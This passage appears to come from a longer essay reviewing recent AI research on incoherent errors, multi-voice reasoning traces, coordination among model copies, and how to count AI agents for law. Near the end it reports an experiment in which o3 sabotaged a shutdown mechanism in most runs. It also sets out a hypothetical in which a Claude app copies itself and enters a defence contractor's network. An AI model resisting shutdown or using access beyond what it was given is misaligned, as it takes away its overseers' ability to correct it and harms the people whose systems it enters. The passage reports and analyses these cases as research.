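### Mistakes that vary

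One can also ask whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 100, and error is the average squared distance from it. A model that always answers 110 has a bias² of 100 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. If a model answers 100 half the time and 120 the other half, its bias² and variance are both 100. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". In these examples, it is 0, 1 and 0.5.

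On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, this share was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones still varied more, though they were about as accurate. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share for all but one model. So a larger budget may make a model a little more consistent, even though an attempt that happens to run long may be a sign that the model is lost.

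In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions, but about the same share or a larger one on the hardest. This share can rise even as a model improves. If bias² falls from 60 to 20 and variance from 40 to 30, the error halves, but the share from variance rises from 40% to 60%.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. Even if that describes the failures well, the system could still have a goal. If a tired accountant makes a different slip every night, her errors are nearly all variance, but she is still trying to get the accounts right. Consistent errors don't prove that a system has a goal either, since a stopped clock gives the same wrong answer every day at noon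 without trying to do anything.

One of the paper's experiments illustrates this. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but a larger share of their remaining error came from variance, because their systematic error fell faster than their variance did. On this measure, the networks became more "incoherent" as they got better at reaching the target.

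A model could also vary between attempts while having a single aim during each one. It might pursue one mistaken goal throughout Monday's run and another throughout Tuesday's, just as the random dictator country serves whichever citizen it has drawn. To test for this, researchers would have to obstruct the model during a run and see whether it looked for another way to reach the same result. The tasks also gave the models little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal consistently, because training had rewarded roughly what the tests measured. Hägele and colleagues accept that bias could come to dominate if developers trained capable models on the wrong objective.

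Variance is fairly easy to reduce when a task can be repeated. Averaging several independent attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias² and variance are both 50, averaging ten attempts reduces the variance to 5, so its share of the error falls from 50% to about 9%. The ten attempts together are steadier than one, as ant colonies were steadier than lone ants. Averaging doesn't help when an attempt does something irreversible, such as deleting files.

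### Voices in a model's reasoning

The text that a model writes while reasoning often reads like an argument between several people. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared two reasoning models with closely related models that answer more directly. On 8,262 problems, the reasoning models far more often wrote questions and then answered them, or switched points of view. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, and a second language model, used as a judge, found seven voices in its reasoning. One voice proposed new wordings, and another objected that a proposal added "deep-seated", which wasn't in the original.

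To test whether this matters, the researchers changed the activity inside a smaller version of R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. One feature responded to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the feature the other way, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

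Strengthening the feature also made the model disagree with itself and check its results more often. But the gain in accuracy may overstate how much conversation helps in general. When the researchers strengthened randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy was only about four percentage points higher than when they strengthened random features of other kinds.

In a training experiment, researchers rewarded a small model for correct answers in the right format. Over 250 rounds of training, its accuracy on the puzzles rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more, though it wasn't rewarded for this. The researchers also first trained some models on examples of several characters solving problems together, and others on examples of a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 rounds of training with rewards, the models that had learned from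 dialogues reached 38% accuracy, and those that had learned from a single voice reached 28%. With a different small model, the figures after 150 rounds were 40% and 18%. The model that had seen no such examples eventually caught up with the one that had learned from dialogues.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) come close to saying that a reasoning model contains several agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they describe what happens inside a seemingly single model as "a community conversation". Kim and colleagues, who include two of the three, are more cautious in the original study. They take no side on whether the text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

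The judge's count of voices can't settle this. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker with two speakers and 69% with four. So it can tell voices apart in a text, but it would also find several voices in a play written by one person.

There is also a simpler explanation for the benefit. The voices may be passive in Sotala's sense, meaning they are different sets of considerations that one system consults in turn. The researchers count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, but one person checking their own arithmetic might say the same thing.

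One could test whether a voice is a subagent by changing the goal of that voice alone. Suppose researchers altered the voice that defends the original meaning so that it defended the rhythm of the sentence instead. If it then found new ways to defend the rhythm, and the other voices kept their old goals, that would be some reason to call it a subagent. The experiment with surprise changed the whole conversation at once, so it doesn't provide this evidence.

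### Ten guessers and one total

When a team is built from separate copies of a language model, its members are known to be separate, but it may still be unclear whether the team is more than a collection of them. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 playing a guessing game. Each copy named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The copies couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

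The game is hard for players who all think alike. If ten players always make the same guess, the total is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach 47. They also tend to overshoot, because they raise their guesses together and then lower them together. To succeed, some players have to behave differently from others.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but none provides alone. Think of a lamp on a staircase with a switch at each end, which is lit only when the switches are in different positions. If you know the position of one switch, you know nothing about whether the lamp is lit. If you know both, you know for certain. One of Riedl's measures is

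S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xₙ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

where Vₜ is how far the group's total is from the target in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is how far player k's guess is from an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. If S is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of the players can explain.

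Two hundred groups played under each of three sets of instructions. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each player a character, with a job, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other players might do. Some players reasoned in character, including one that justified starting near the middle by citing its experience of corralling cattle.

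Riedl found signs of synergy under all three sets of instructions, but mainly in data pooled across groups. Individually, only about 3.5% of the groups passed a test that 5% should pass by chance. The clearer result came from the third set, under which three players' guesses taken together carried information about the group's next error. They didn't do so reliably under the other two sets. The players also settled into more distinct roles under the third set. But three players' guesses carried no more information than those of the most informative pair among them, so the coordination was fairly simple.

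Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three sets of instructions, so better coordination didn't clearly lead to better results. Synergy alone didn't predict success either. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, meaning that players also carried some of the same information. That fits the game, in which players need to respond to the same feedback, but not all in the same way.

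Thinking about the other players can also do harm. When Riedl repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a reasoning model, some players got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to reconcile their own strategies with the feedback on the group.

Synergy isn't enough for agency, because the lamp and its switches have it. Riedl also warns against taking it as a sign of sophisticated thought. The causal test would be more informative. One could replace a player with a program that always guesses 50 and see whether the others lower their guesses to compensate. If groups did this reliably, and also adjusted when the target changed, that would be good reason to treat each group as one agent trying to reach a total.

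### How many agents a set of copies is

Riedl decided how many players to start, but agents are harder to count when a model makes its own copies. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets the Claude app on his phone speed up his internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends out some small, cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody can say which AI made the decision.

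Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to penalise AI agents directly, so they propose counting agents by their goals. They compare two cases involving identical twins, Anna and Betty. In the first, Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna then won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. In the second, each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants. Punishing one while the other carries on would deter neither, so the law should treat them as one agent.

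This may be the right way to count for deterrence, but sharing goals doesn't make two agents one, as the example of the two friends and the cafés showed. Arbel and colleagues also appeal to an idea they trace to John Locke, that mental states belong to one thinker if they are disposed to interact in the right way.

Counting agents by their goals can give a different answer from counting them by their interaction. Suppose eighteen copies of Claude all want faster connections for everyone, but each works on a different household's router and none communicates with the others. They are one agent by the first method and eighteen by the second. If the copies start to share what they find, so that a fault one copy discovers changes what the rest try next, the case for counting them as one agent becomes much stronger.

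Copying also makes it unclear what a model's goals are about. If you want to climb Kilimanjaro, you won't be satisfied when your friend climbs it. A model might likewise want to be the one that helps the user, or it might be content for any copy to do so. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than the model. Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. That is possible, but the models may instead have been responding to the dramatic wording, because they learned from text containing many stories about machines that fear death.

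Large teams of agents already exist. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, say it can direct up to 100 "sub-agents", though engineers use this word for any helper program, whether or not it has its own goals. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They also mention that AI systems have translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

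The parts of a program that size have to fit together. If one agent renames a function, every part that uses it has to change too. The agents don't need to share a plan for this to happen, because automatic checks can reject code that doesn't fit and a human supervisor can decide what to do next. The finished program is therefore evidence of coordination, but we would have to remove the checks or the supervisor to find out how much of that coordination came from the agents.

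The number of agents can also change during a task. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into copies, give each copy part of the work and then recombine the results. If a copy reports back and stops running, one agent may be left, as when two slime moulds fuse. While the copy is still running, the number of agents depends partly on how much of what it learns affects the others, and how soon.

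Arbel and colleagues propose a legal remedy that doesn't require solving the problem of counting first. Humans would own a new kind of company, run by AI systems, that could hold property and be sued. Each company would have a secure digital certificate, and only systems with permission to use it could spend the company's money or buy the computing power they need to run. Those in charge would then have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, and companies that chose badly would tend to run out of money. If this worked, each surviving company would behave roughly like one agent, however many models it contained. Nobody has tried it, and human companies often survive for years while their departments work against each other.
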